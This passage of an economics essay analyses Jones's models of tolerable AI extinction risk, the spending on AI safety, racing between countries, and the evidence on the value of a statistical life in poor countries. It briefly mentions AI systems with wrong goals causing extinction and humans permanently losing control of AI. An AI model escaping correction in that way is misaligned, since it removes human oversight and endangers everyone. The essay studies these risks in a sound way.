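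The cutoff is then 1/14, about 7%, for the American and 5/14, about 36%, for the person on $8,000. Infinite wealth justifies barely more risk for the American than 10% growth did. It adds only nine percentage points even for the poorer person, because 10% growth would already bring them close to the ceiling within a few decades.

Longer life raises the American's cutoff much more than greater wealth does. If the AI also halved ordinary mortality, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life do not have diminishing returns the way extra consumption does.

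*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones as finding that explosive growth outweighs the extinction risk only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. That is a fair summary for the average American. But at an income of $8,000 a year, the tolerable extinction risk is 27% even with a curvature of 2 (logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1) and no large gain in life expectancy.

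### When the danger comes later

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes several ways AI could cause extinction, some of them long after it goes into use. The paper assumes that growth becomes explosive only if AI takes over most important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. An AI with the wrong goals might then cause extinction at once. One that began with good goals might do so decades later, if circumstances changed and nobody could correct it any more. The danger could also build up gradually as a side effect of growth, through pollution, new weapons or damage to people's minds.

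In the central case, AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, the discount rate is 3%, and the curvature of utility is 1.5. The table shows the highest extinction risk a planner would accept in that case and when curvature is 1 or 2.

| Form of the risk | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction at once | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date, if extinction is certain | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
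| Chance of extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% chance at once | any | 1.2% | none |
| Yearly risk that grows with consumption, at its highest level | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

Growiec and Prettner also model a yearly extinction risk that rises with the logarithm of consumption, without an upper limit. At a curvature of 1.5, they find that a planner should never build the AI. Even a slow rise in risk would eventually make extinction certain, and faster growth would bring it sooner.

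When curvature is above that of log utility, these cutoffs are far below Jones's. If we put a curvature of 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate into Jones's second model, the average American's cutoff is 16%, not 0.28%. Most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how much people lose by dying. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, at which life is worth as much as death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be about 85 cents a year, and a year of life would be worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

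That is hard to reconcile with what people pay for safety. If subsistence were $400 a year instead, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 6%. The very small numbers are therefore weak evidence that a planner should refuse almost any risk. The cutoff depends heavily on the consumption level at which the model assumes life becomes worth living. The VSL of rich countries is a better guide to that level than an arbitrary unit of consumption.

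Even with Growiec and Prettner's numbers, a poorer population would accept a higher risk of extinction. Cutting consumption to a fifth slightly more than doubles the tolerable risk, from 0.28% to about 0.6%, but both figures are so low that the difference would rarely change a decision.

Delay also leaves the gap between rich and poor in place. If an AI would bring 10% growth followed by certain extinction, Jones's second model with a curvature of 2 implies that the average American would be better off with it only if extinction is at least 152 years away, while 72 years is enough for the person on $8,000. Most of the poorer person's gain comes in the first few decades, when consumption is still low and each increase adds more utility, so they lose less if extinction later ends the growth.

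### What the models leave out

In both of his models, Jones assumes a fixed risk that nobody can reduce. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay the AI while researchers make it safer, and to use calculations like his only once they can't reduce the risk any further. In a separate paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and that many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

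Houlden modelled a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did more harm than good because it delayed growth of 30% a year. It helped only when the curvature of utility was low and either the discount rate was low or research during the pause cut the risk to 0.9%.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the research itself and gets a much more favourable result. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. In Gan's main scenario, going at full speed leads to a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. If the company first spends up to a year putting all its computing power into safety research, and then follows its original development path, that chance falls to 8%. By then it has more computers, so it can follow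 the same path with a smaller share of them and put the rest into safety. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But if waiting a year could reduce the risk by anything like this much, a one-time choice between a risky AI and no AI is the wrong choice to model, for rich and poor countries alike.

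Both models give everyone in a country the same consumption and the same growth. Jones writes in his 2026 slides that most people live mainly by selling their labour, and that this is likely to change. A country could then have 10% growth while many of its people got little of it. If only half of Americans got 10% growth and the other half stayed at 2%, then with a curvature of 2, the country's cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, and the half still at 2% should accept no risk.

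The models treat the probability of extinction as known. Lashkari suggests a planner who dislikes not knowing it and judges each option by the worst plausible probability. If the yearly risk could be either 1% or 2%, such a planner would refuse the AI for the American but, with the curvatures used here, would still switch it on for the person on $8,000. Lashkari also asks about disasters that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment or a few people holding most of the economic and political power. Poor people might have more to fear from those than from extinction if they would lose what little income or influence they have. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* questions the assumption that an AI with the wrong goals would harm people at all, and calls for economists to study what such an AI would have reason to do.

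Jones's planner counts extinction only as the sum of individual deaths. But a society can recover from ordinary deaths because people have children, and nobody has children after extinction. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds this difference into its formula for social welfare, in which births offset ordinary deaths but nothing is added to the total after extinction.

The tolerable extinction risk depends on how a planner values additional people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If every additional person counts equally, the tolerable risk in the model is 52%. If additional people count for less as the population grows, it is 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value falls.

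A planner could also treat extinction as a further loss on top of all the individual deaths. Suppose that loss were 350 in the units of the second model, equal to the most a person could get from unlimited consumption. At a curvature of 2, the American's cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%, and the cutoff for the person on $8,000 would fall from 27% to 13%. The poorer person would still accept about five times as much risk as the American.

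## Whether rich countries should accept less AI risk

In Jones's models, the average American has a lower risk cutoff than a poorer person whenever curvature is 1 or more. A rich country could act on its lower cutoff by refusing or delaying an AI that is too dangerous, or by paying to make it safer. Economists had argued for both responses in medicine and in technology generally before Jones applied the argument to AI.

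### More things or more years

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Charles Jones concluded that it made sense for Americans to spend a growing share of their income on health. People who get richer can spend the extra money on more goods each year or on living longer. Each further car or holiday adds less wellbeing than the last one, but an extra year of life adds a whole year of wellbeing. So people should shift their spending towards staying alive as their incomes rise. Hall and Jones projected that the best share to spend on health would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century.

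The size of the effect depends on the curvature of the utility function. Suppose the average American's consumption doubles to $80,000 a year. With log utility, which has a curvature of 1, the value of a life-year rises from 6 to 6.7 years of consumption, and each year of consumption is worth twice as much money. The American would therefore pay 2.2 times as much for the same small cut in risk. They would pay 2.6 times as much at a curvature of 1.25, and 4.3 times as much at 2.

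Americans have spent a growing share of their income on health, but this is weak evidence for the theory, because insurance, an ageing population and new treatments would also raise spending. In the studies Lashkari lists, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises no faster than income, which is evidence against the theory.

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones extended the idea to technologies that raise incomes but can also kill people. As he later summarized it, life gets more valuable as people get richer, so it may be best to slow or even stop the development of risky technologies. In one of his models, which resembles Russian roulette, each new technology will probably make everyone richer but has some chance of causing a disaster, and a society that is already rich has less reason to take that risk again.

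### Paying for a safer AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that someone will build the AI anyway and asks what Americans should pay to make it less dangerous. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arrives over two decades, spreading the payment over that period would cost roughly 5% of GDP each year.

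That calculation assumes the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model in which it removes only some of it. People spend a share x of GDP on safety every year for ten years, and then face a one-time risk of extinction:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. In the central case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The central case also sets curvature at 2 and counts only people now alive.

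More spending makes people safer later but poorer now. In Jones's central case, the best balance is spending 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then ran the model 10 million times, drawing random values from wide ranges for the size of the risk, the removable fraction, the effectiveness of spending, the VSL and the length of the period.

| Assumptions | Best spending, average share of GDP | Runs in which at least 1% of GDP is best | Runs in which nothing is best |
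|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of up to 2%, only people now alive count | 8.1% | 65% | 33% |
| Same risk, one future generation also counts | 18.4% | 84% | 15% |
| Risk of up to 10%, only people now alive count | 20.7% | 87% | 13% |

Spending nothing is best mostly in runs that combine a low risk with ineffective spending. The 65% depends on ranges that Jones chose, and nobody has measured how well the spending works, so it is not the probability that the United States should spend 1% of GDP.

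The percentages also look too high. In the central case, spending a year's GDP on safety costs each American $85,000 and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption and the cost of safety in ten-year periods, without converting between them. That would make safety look about ten times as valuable as it is.

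It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the US should spend much more on reducing AI risk. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones said it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of US GDP. He guessed that all the companies together were spending about $1 billion. The $100 billion comes to $294 per American, which is worth paying if each year's spending lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points.

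Under the assumptions in Jones's central case, including a 1% risk, spending $100 billion a year would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points, which isn't enough to justify the cost. But in a survey Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median risk estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same spending would lower the risk by 0.006 points and be worth about twice its cost. So the case for $100 billion a year depends on taking the researchers' estimates seriously, or on the first money spent being more effective than Jones assumes. He admits he doesn't know what the money should be spent on.

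### Asteroids and who would pay

The economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest much more in reducing existential risk from AI, but doubts that the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people would pay to prevent extinction. She points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that the VSL comes from settings such as car safety, where nobody expects humanity to die out and the people who pay get most of the protection.

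Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, which can also destroy a city or a civilization. The United States spent at most $3 billion over about ten years on finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them. Chevalier roughly estimates that this cut the chance of an asteroid killing the US population in the following decade by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, that implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

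This is better evidence about what governments do than about what people want. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. Chevalier suggests that voters struggle to judge small probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. The problem may be worse for AI, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path but experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

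Jones doesn't say who would pay. The calculation for $100 billion counts only American lives, so if the spending works well enough, it is worthwhile for Americans even if no other country contributes. In a small, rich country like Denmark, six million people paying $294 each would raise $1.8 billion, which would have to lower the risk by as much as the American $100 billion to be worthwhile for them. They would do better to let the Americans pay. At a curvature of 1.25, a person on $8,000 a year would pay only about an eleventh as much as the American for the same cut in risk. Most of the money would therefore have to come from a few large, rich countries.

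### When the harm comes first

In the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones still expects AI to change the economy profoundly within decades, and thinks growth could pass 5% a year once machines do almost everything. But weak links could delay this growth. Jones illustrates the delay in his May 2026 slides with software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer. If the dangers of AI are not delayed as well, rich countries have a further reason for caution.

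In Jones's second model, people take the risk once. If they take it on the first day but have to wait twenty years for 10% growth to begin, the average American's cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.3% at a curvature of 2.

In the same slides, Jones repeats the $100 billion figure and asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and use the revenue to subsidize safety. He argues that AI companies don't take into account the risks they impose on everyone else. According to a note printed with a Chinese translation of the article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the AI company Anthropic approached him once the article was in proof, and he has been a paid employee there, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, 2026. The job can't have shaped the article or his earlier papers, but it is relevant to anything he writes later about how much risk AI companies should take.

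### Whether faster growth brings safety

In Jones's models of whether to use AI, refusing it carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this is wrong if any dangerous technology already exists. A world that stops developing still has nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses, and runs some risk from them every year. If it stayed that way for long enough, a catastrophe would become almost certain.

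Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year until it develops better defences that make it safe. If this takes fifty years, the total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes twenty-five years and the total risk is 4.9%. Faster progress may make particular years more dangerous, because the riskiest inventions arrive sooner, but it also shortens the time people are exposed to the danger.

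The example assumes that safety comes eventually. An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), explains why it might. Each year, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, out of what technology makes possible. While people are poor, they want the consumption and accept the new dangers that come with it. Once they are rich, further consumption adds little and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share of their possible consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. This is the same reasoning as in Hall and Jones, but here it supports faster growth, which makes people rich enough to want safety sooner.

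In that version, the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. As a result, a society that keeps its living standards fixed and puts every further gain from technology into safety will keep getting safer. That is plausible for pandemics, where money buys vaccines and better ventilation. It may not hold for an AI more capable than the people trying to control it, if nobody knows how to make such a system safe at any price.

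The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model on related grounds. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he argued that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the gravest risks probably come from technology itself. The 2024 version partly addresses this objection by making the risk rise directly with technology, but it still relies on governments to buy safety when it becomes worth the price.

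The theory is a good argument against slowing all technology, but a much weaker one against slowing AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technology. They also give an example in which speeding up one kind of technology backfires, because safety measures improve only with time, however fast the dangerous technology advances. If the technology advances slowly enough, humanity has some chance of lasting survival, but if it advances too fast, catastrophe is certain. Laws and international agreements may be safety measures of this kind, since they take years to negotiate even if AI improves every month.

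It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. If each new AI model carries a fixed risk when someone first switches it on, as in Jones's second model, reaching it sooner or later doesn't lower that risk unless people use the extra time to make the model safer. Gan adds that slowing down keeps existing models in use for longer, so any danger they pose has more time to cause harm. A slowdown without safety research could therefore leave a rich country worse off.

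Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it growth and safety conflict. The theory does not imply that 10% growth driven by AI is below that rate. A rich country could accept the argument and still hold back its most dangerous AI while speeding up medicine, clean energy and safety research.

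### Why rich countries build the most dangerous AI

These models recommend that the richest countries be the most cautious about AI, but American companies build many of the most advanced systems, and their main rivals are in China, which is much poorer per person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He writes that neither race faces meaningful regulation and that only money and physical limits constrain them.

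Jones has suggested that the people who run AI companies may mind risk less than other people do, but he offers no measurements, and their wealth should make them more careful. A founder who spends $40 million a year consumes a thousand times as much as the average American. In Jones's second model with log utility, the founder's cutoff is 22%, compared with 36% for the average American. At a curvature of 2, the founder's cutoff is about 1 in 20,000. To accept more risk than most people, founders would need a much flatter utility curve or would have to want something other than consumption, such as the chance to become the most famous person in history, which Jones mentions in his San Francisco talk.

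Hope for better health is a more respectable motive for accepting AI risk. In Jones's model, an AI that halved ordinary mortality would raise the average American's cutoff about sixfold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, suggests that health gains could matter more to people than growth. Such gains could justify switching on a risky AI, especially for people too old or ill to wait for a safer one. But they don't explain why companies and governments spend so little on safety, since people who expect to live longer have more to lose.

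Some of those responsible may not believe in the danger. The survey suggests that AI researchers take it seriously, and at a curvature of 2 their median estimate is at or above the most that the average American should accept. There is less evidence about politicians. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroids in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. They could have done so because they didn't believe in the danger, or because they believed in it but saw no votes in addressing it. Governments also spend only about a tenth of what the VSL would justify on asteroid defence, which involves no race and little profit, so some of the neglect of AI risk probably has causes unrelated to AI.

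Rivalry best explains why people who say they fear AI keep building it. Several leading AI companies said they were concerned about safety when they began. Jones compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The head of each company reasons that if they stopped, the others would continue and the danger would remain, so they might as well race and try to be careful. All of them might prefer to slow down together. The evidence for this explanation is mostly what the companies and their leaders say, and someone who wanted to race anyway would have reason to say the same.

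Governments face a similar problem. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival would then switch on an equally dangerous AI, stopping alone would only delay the risk to Americans by about a year, though that year would be valuable if researchers used it well. Chevalier warns that countries with more to gain from immediate growth might even raise the risk deliberately for strategic reasons.

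Jones thinks the United States and China could make a deal, because neither wants to race ahead and kill everyone. In his San Francisco talk, he compares a race between two countries to the danger from nuclear weapons, which he thinks was manageable because only two sides needed watching. He proposes that both countries tax AI chips heavily, perhaps at ten times their price, and that outside inspectors check compliance. He accepts that this would delay cures for diseases such as cancer. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

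## Whether people in poor countries would accept more risk

Most of the examples so far have used a poorer person who lives on $8,000 a year. Jones's formulas imply that this person would accept more risk than the average American. At much lower incomes, most versions of the formulas stop making sense, and the reason also casts some doubt on the result at $8,000.

### Where the formula makes life worse than death

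Jones adds a constant to his utility formula to make life better than death, and he chose it to fit what Americans pay for safety. The formula may not give a sensible value of life for someone fifty times poorer. Each version has a break-even level of consumption, below which a person would be better off dead according to the formula.

| Curvature (γ) | Break-even consumption per year |
|---|---|
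| 1 | $100 |
| 1.25 | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $5,700 |
| 3 | $11,100 |

A higher curvature makes the American more cautious, but it also puts more people below the break-even level. At a curvature of 2, a large part of humanity is below it. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give India's national income per person in 2015 as $6,060, adjusted for local prices. Some of that income was invested, so the average Indian probably consumed less than $5,700.

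For *A New Experimental Method for Estimating Demand for Non-market Goods*, Killeen (2025) surveyed 1,425 motorcycle-taxi passengers in Nairobi, whose median income was $4,762 a year. They were willing to give up cash for a helmet, and gave up more if they thought it was more likely to save their life, which implies that they were better off alive.

This can go badly wrong in the second model, in which people take the risk once. At a curvature of 2, the person on $800 has a total utility of −900 without the AI and −67 with it. An AI that was certain to kill everyone would give a total utility of zero, which is higher than either. Someone on $3,000 a year has a positive total, because 2% growth would eventually lift them above the break-even level, but they would accept a 93% risk of extinction. The 27% cutoff for the person on $8,000 comes from the same formula, at an income not far above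 the point where it breaks down.

### Repairing the formula

The simplest fix is to use log utility. The break-even level is then about $100 a year, which hardly anyone could survive on, and a year of life is worth about two years of consumption to the person on $800. The poor still accept more risk than the rich, but the rich are no longer cautious. In the second model, the cutoffs are 36% for the American, 43% for the person on $8,000 and 56% for the person on $800.

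We could also keep a curvature of 2 and make the constant larger, on the grounds that much of what makes life good has little to do with consumption. Suppose we raise it until a year of life is worth one year of consumption to the person on $800, which is the lowest value Rosen thought reasonable. A year of life would then be worth 99 years of consumption to the average American. The American's VSL would be about $158 million, and they would pay $1,580 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, when the evidence suggests about $100. Their cutoff would fall to 0.3%, against 18% for the person on $800. This change preserves the conclusion that poor people would accept more risk, but it contradicts the data Jones used to build the model.

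A more complicated utility curve could be nearly logarithmic at low incomes and bend more sharply at high ones. Such a curve would imply both that poor people's lives are worth living and that Americans are cautious about risk. But the life ratings that Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo studied show no sign of this bend, since average curvature was no higher in developed countries than in developing ones.

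The last repair is to calibrate each country separately, choosing the constant to fit what people there pay for safety. This seems to follow the evidence most closely, since it doesn't use American behaviour to estimate how much Kenyans value being alive. But it can give a strange result when a planner compares countries. Suppose people everywhere value a year of life at six times their own annual consumption. If curvature is 2 and the planner uses the same curve to value everyone's extra dollars, a year of life on $800 counts for fifty times as much wellbeing as a year on $40,000. With log utility the two years count equally, which is easier to believe.

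### Turning the premise into a testable claim

In Jones's formula for the risk cutoff, a person's consumption matters only through v, the value of a life-year as a multiple of consumption. Two people with the same v and the same curvature of utility who expect the same growth rates therefore have the same cutoff, even if one is fifty times richer. Premise 2, that tolerable risk falls as income rises, holds only if v is lower for poor people.

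Economists can check this by comparing what people at different incomes pay for safety. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If it is 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere, v is also the same, and poor people tolerate the same risk as rich people for the same percentage growth. Poor people tolerate more risk than rich people if the elasticity is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

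Near the American average, Jones's model implies an elasticity of about 1.2 with log utility, 1.4 at a curvature of 1.25 and 2.2 at a curvature of 2. Averaged over the range from $8,000 to $40,000, the elasticities are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.7.

The next table instead uses the elasticity to find v at lower incomes, assuming that v is 6 for the average American. It then puts these values into the second model with a curvature of 1.25. The American's cutoff is 17% in every row.

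| Income elasticity of the VSL | v on $8,000 | Cutoff on $8,000 | v on $800 | Cutoff on $800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14% | 13.1 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 17% | 6.0 | 17% |
| 1.1 | 5.1 | 19% | 4.1 | 23% |
| 1.2 | 4.3 | 22% | 2.7 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 29% | 0.8 | 46% |

At a curvature of 2, the elasticity matters even more. The cutoff for the person on $8,000 was 27% when v came from the model. It falls to 9.5% with an elasticity of 1.5 and to 4.9%, the same as the American's, with an elasticity of 1.

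### Comparing countries

Many VSL studies look at wages. If two jobs are alike except that one kills one more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the workers are in effect valuing a statistical life at $10 million. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) collected 953 estimates from 68 such studies and found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 in other countries. The wider of its two confidence intervals for other countries runs from 0.8 to 1.4.

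At an elasticity of 0.6, an American on $20,000 a year has a v of about 8 and a cutoff of 14%, lower than the average American's 17%. This conflicts with Jones's statement that people on low incomes in the United States would also be more willing to gamble.

The result for other countries is weaker evidence about poor people than it seems. Of the 13 countries outside the United States, only India and Pakistan were not rich. Viscusi and Masterman also gave each study its own baseline, so the elasticity comes from comparing groups within the same study rather than, for example, Indian workers with American ones. The underlying numbers are also suspect, because the average VSL was $15.6 million outside the United States and $13.0 million inside it, although the workers outside earned about a third less. Viscusi and Masterman think researchers elsewhere treat American figures as the normal answer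 and tend not to publish results far below them. If so, the true VSL in poorer countries is lower than the published estimates.

An elasticity as low as the American one can't hold all the way down to $800 a year. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, call values of 0.4 to 0.6 "nonsensical" for much poorer populations. At 0.5, the person on $800 would have a VSL of $1.4 million and would pay $141, or 18% of a year's consumption, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The average American would pay only 2.5%, even though poor people have to buy food first. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, use surveys that ask people what they would pay and find an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

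Robinson and colleagues looked for good studies in any country that had been poor or middle-income in the previous twenty years. They found 26, from 15 countries, none of which was still a low-income country. Many had weaknesses. For example, people should be willing to pay more for a larger cut in risk, but only ten of the 18 surveys tested this, and only six of those found that people were.

The elasticities they calculated from 15 of the results averaged 1.5, which would support premise 2. But they had first dropped 12 results as implausible, either because the VSL was less than 20 times national income per person or because it was a higher multiple of income than in the United States. The second rule guarantees an elasticity above 1, because it removes every result that would have given a lower one. Their reason for the rule, that poor people must spend a larger share of their money on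 necessities, is sensible, but using the 1.5 average to support premise 2 partly assumes what the premise needs to show.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a much larger review in 2025, *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. The average VSL in the review is about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. The chapter on income, *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, uses 276 studies from 49 countries and mostly finds elasticities of 1.0 to 1.1. One of the main estimates, 1.02, has a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49, so the data are compatible with poor people accepting either more risk or less. Within low- and middle-income countries alone, the estimates run from 1.16 to 2.14.

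In January 2026, a group led by World Health Organization staff chose an elasticity for valuing the lives that cleaner air and climate policies could save. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) uses a main elasticity of 1.0 and tests 1.5 for low-income countries. Raising it to 1.5 lowers the average VSL in those countries from $360,000 to $60,000. The group had more studies from poor countries than Robinson and colleagues did, but still only 17 from low- and lower-middle-income countries, and only three of the countries were low-income. They present the method as a stopgap, not as the WHO's recommended method.

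These comparisons support an elasticity between 1 and 1.5, with more evidence for the lower half of that range. A curvature of 2 would require an elasticity of about 2.7 between incomes of $8,000 and $40,000, far above any of the central estimates. So poor people probably tolerate somewhat more risk for the same percentage growth, but not five times as much, and perhaps no more at all.

### Studies in Africa

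A few researchers have measured the VSL in African countries directly, and their results differ enormously.

León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied how people travelling to and from Sierra Leone's international airport chose between transport options that differed in price and danger. Travellers from many countries faced the same choice, so they could be compared directly. An earlier version, León and Miguel (2013), *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, gives a VSL of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, with an income elasticity of 1.77. This is the strongest support for premise 2 among these studies, but most people in Sierra Leone never take an international flight. Killeen puts incomes in the sample at around $75,000, so the study compares two well-off groups.

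Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, surveyed people much more like the person on $800. In 2019 they asked 1,820 people from poor households in Kenya and Ghana what they would pay to lower their own risk of death and their children's. The interviewers first taught each person about probability with pictures and stories, and tested whether they understood it. They also let people spread the payments over ten years, since few could have paid a large sum at once.

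The resulting VSL was between $67,000 and $90,000, adjusted for local prices. Average consumption was $329 a year, apparently at market exchange rates. A dollar buys two or three times as much in these countries, so that is very roughly $800 at American prices. The VSL would be about 80 to 110 times a year's consumption, compared with 250 times for the average American, and the elasticity between the two would be about 1.2 or 1.3. Log utility predicts a VSL of $67,000 for someone on $800, which matches the low end of the estimate, though some of that must be luck because the conversion is so rough. If the $329 had already been adjusted for local prices, the elasticity would be about 1 and premise 2 would fail.

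GiveWell, the charity evaluator that worked with Redfern and colleagues, has since counted preventing the death of someone aged 15 to 49 as 104 times as good as doubling a person's consumption for a year. With log utility and 40 years left to live, that makes a year of life worth 1.8 years of consumption, close to the 2.1 that the model gives at $800. GiveWell drew on the survey to set its number, so this isn't independent evidence.

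Killeen's experiment in Nairobi produced a figure about three hundred times lower. He randomly assigned passengers to hear that a helmet cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 42%, that it cuts the risk by 70%, or nothing about it. He then asked how likely they thought a helmet was to save their life, and gave them a real choice between a helmet and various amounts of cash. People who heard nothing put the chance at 2.22% on average, while those who heard the 42% figure put it at 1.41% and valued the helmet about $3 less. Using all the groups, Killeen estimated a VSL of $224, or 5% of a year's income, with a confidence interval from $34 to $429.

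Within the sample, the VSL rose with income at an elasticity of about 1.14. But comparing these passengers with Americans gives a far higher elasticity, because the passengers' VSL is a twentieth of a year's income and the American VSL is well over a hundred times a year's income. Taken literally, the passengers' VSL implies that they value each year of life at less than half a day's income. In the second model with a curvature of 1.25, someone with a v that low would accept an extinction risk of 64%.

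Other evidence also suggests that people in the region spend little on safety. Michael Kremer and colleagues studied how much rural Kenyan families valued cleaner water, which protects young children from disease. Killeen places his estimate near theirs, at the low end of the range for poor countries. He also cites a study in which only 40% of pregnant women bought a mosquito net for $0.60, which implies that the others turned down protection at a cost of less than $200 per life saved.

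### Preference, cash or information

If poor people spend little on safety because they would rather have other things, their behaviour supports premise 2, but the support is much weaker if they do so because they have no cash or don't know the risks.

Killeen tried to rule out a shortage of cash by offering the helmet for free. But someone who can't borrow may need money this week for rent or a sick child, and take cash instead of the helmet even though they would prefer the helmet if they could pay over a year. IDinsight, the research organisation that ran the survey in Kenya and Ghana, notes that people may show a higher VSL when they can borrow, even if their lifetime income is the same. Redfern and colleagues probably got such a high number partly because they let people pay over ten years and partly because nobody actually had to pay.

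Killeen replies that a shortage of cash makes extra consumption more valuable to a person, so the estimate should account for it. This is a good reply when an aid agency is choosing between giving people helmets and giving them money. It works less well for AI, because people would be risking the rest of their lives for decades of growth, and being short of cash this week has little to do with how good those decades would be.

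Passengers in Nairobi were poorly informed about their risk. Those who rode more often faced more danger but did not report a higher risk. People interviewed on a rainy day reported about twice the risk of people interviewed on a dry one, although the question was about the next five years. Killeen's method uses what each person believed, so it can still work when those beliefs are mistaken, but it assumes that the small probabilities people report match the ones they act on. He ran several checks and found no sign of a serious problem. Even so, standard methods applied to the same passengers gave estimates from below zero to more than $380,000.

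Some of the low spending probably reflects people's preferences. Killeen points out that people in poor countries often fail to take up cheap health products even after researchers have addressed the obstacles of cash, information and habit. Buying a life-saving product that costs a day's wages leaves less money for food and school fees, so it is reasonable to buy the food instead.

A deeper problem is that all these studies concern tiny risks, and nobody would accept certain death at the same rate. A Nairobi passenger with a VSL of $224 would not agree to die for eighteen days' income. Killeen warns against using his estimate even for HIV treatment, which prevents a large chance of death. The risk cutoffs in Jones's models run from a few percent to more than half, so applying any VSL to them means extrapolating the utility curve far beyond the evidence. This is true for Americans too, but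 it matters more for poor people because their VSL is already so uncertain.

### Optimism about AI and consent to its risks

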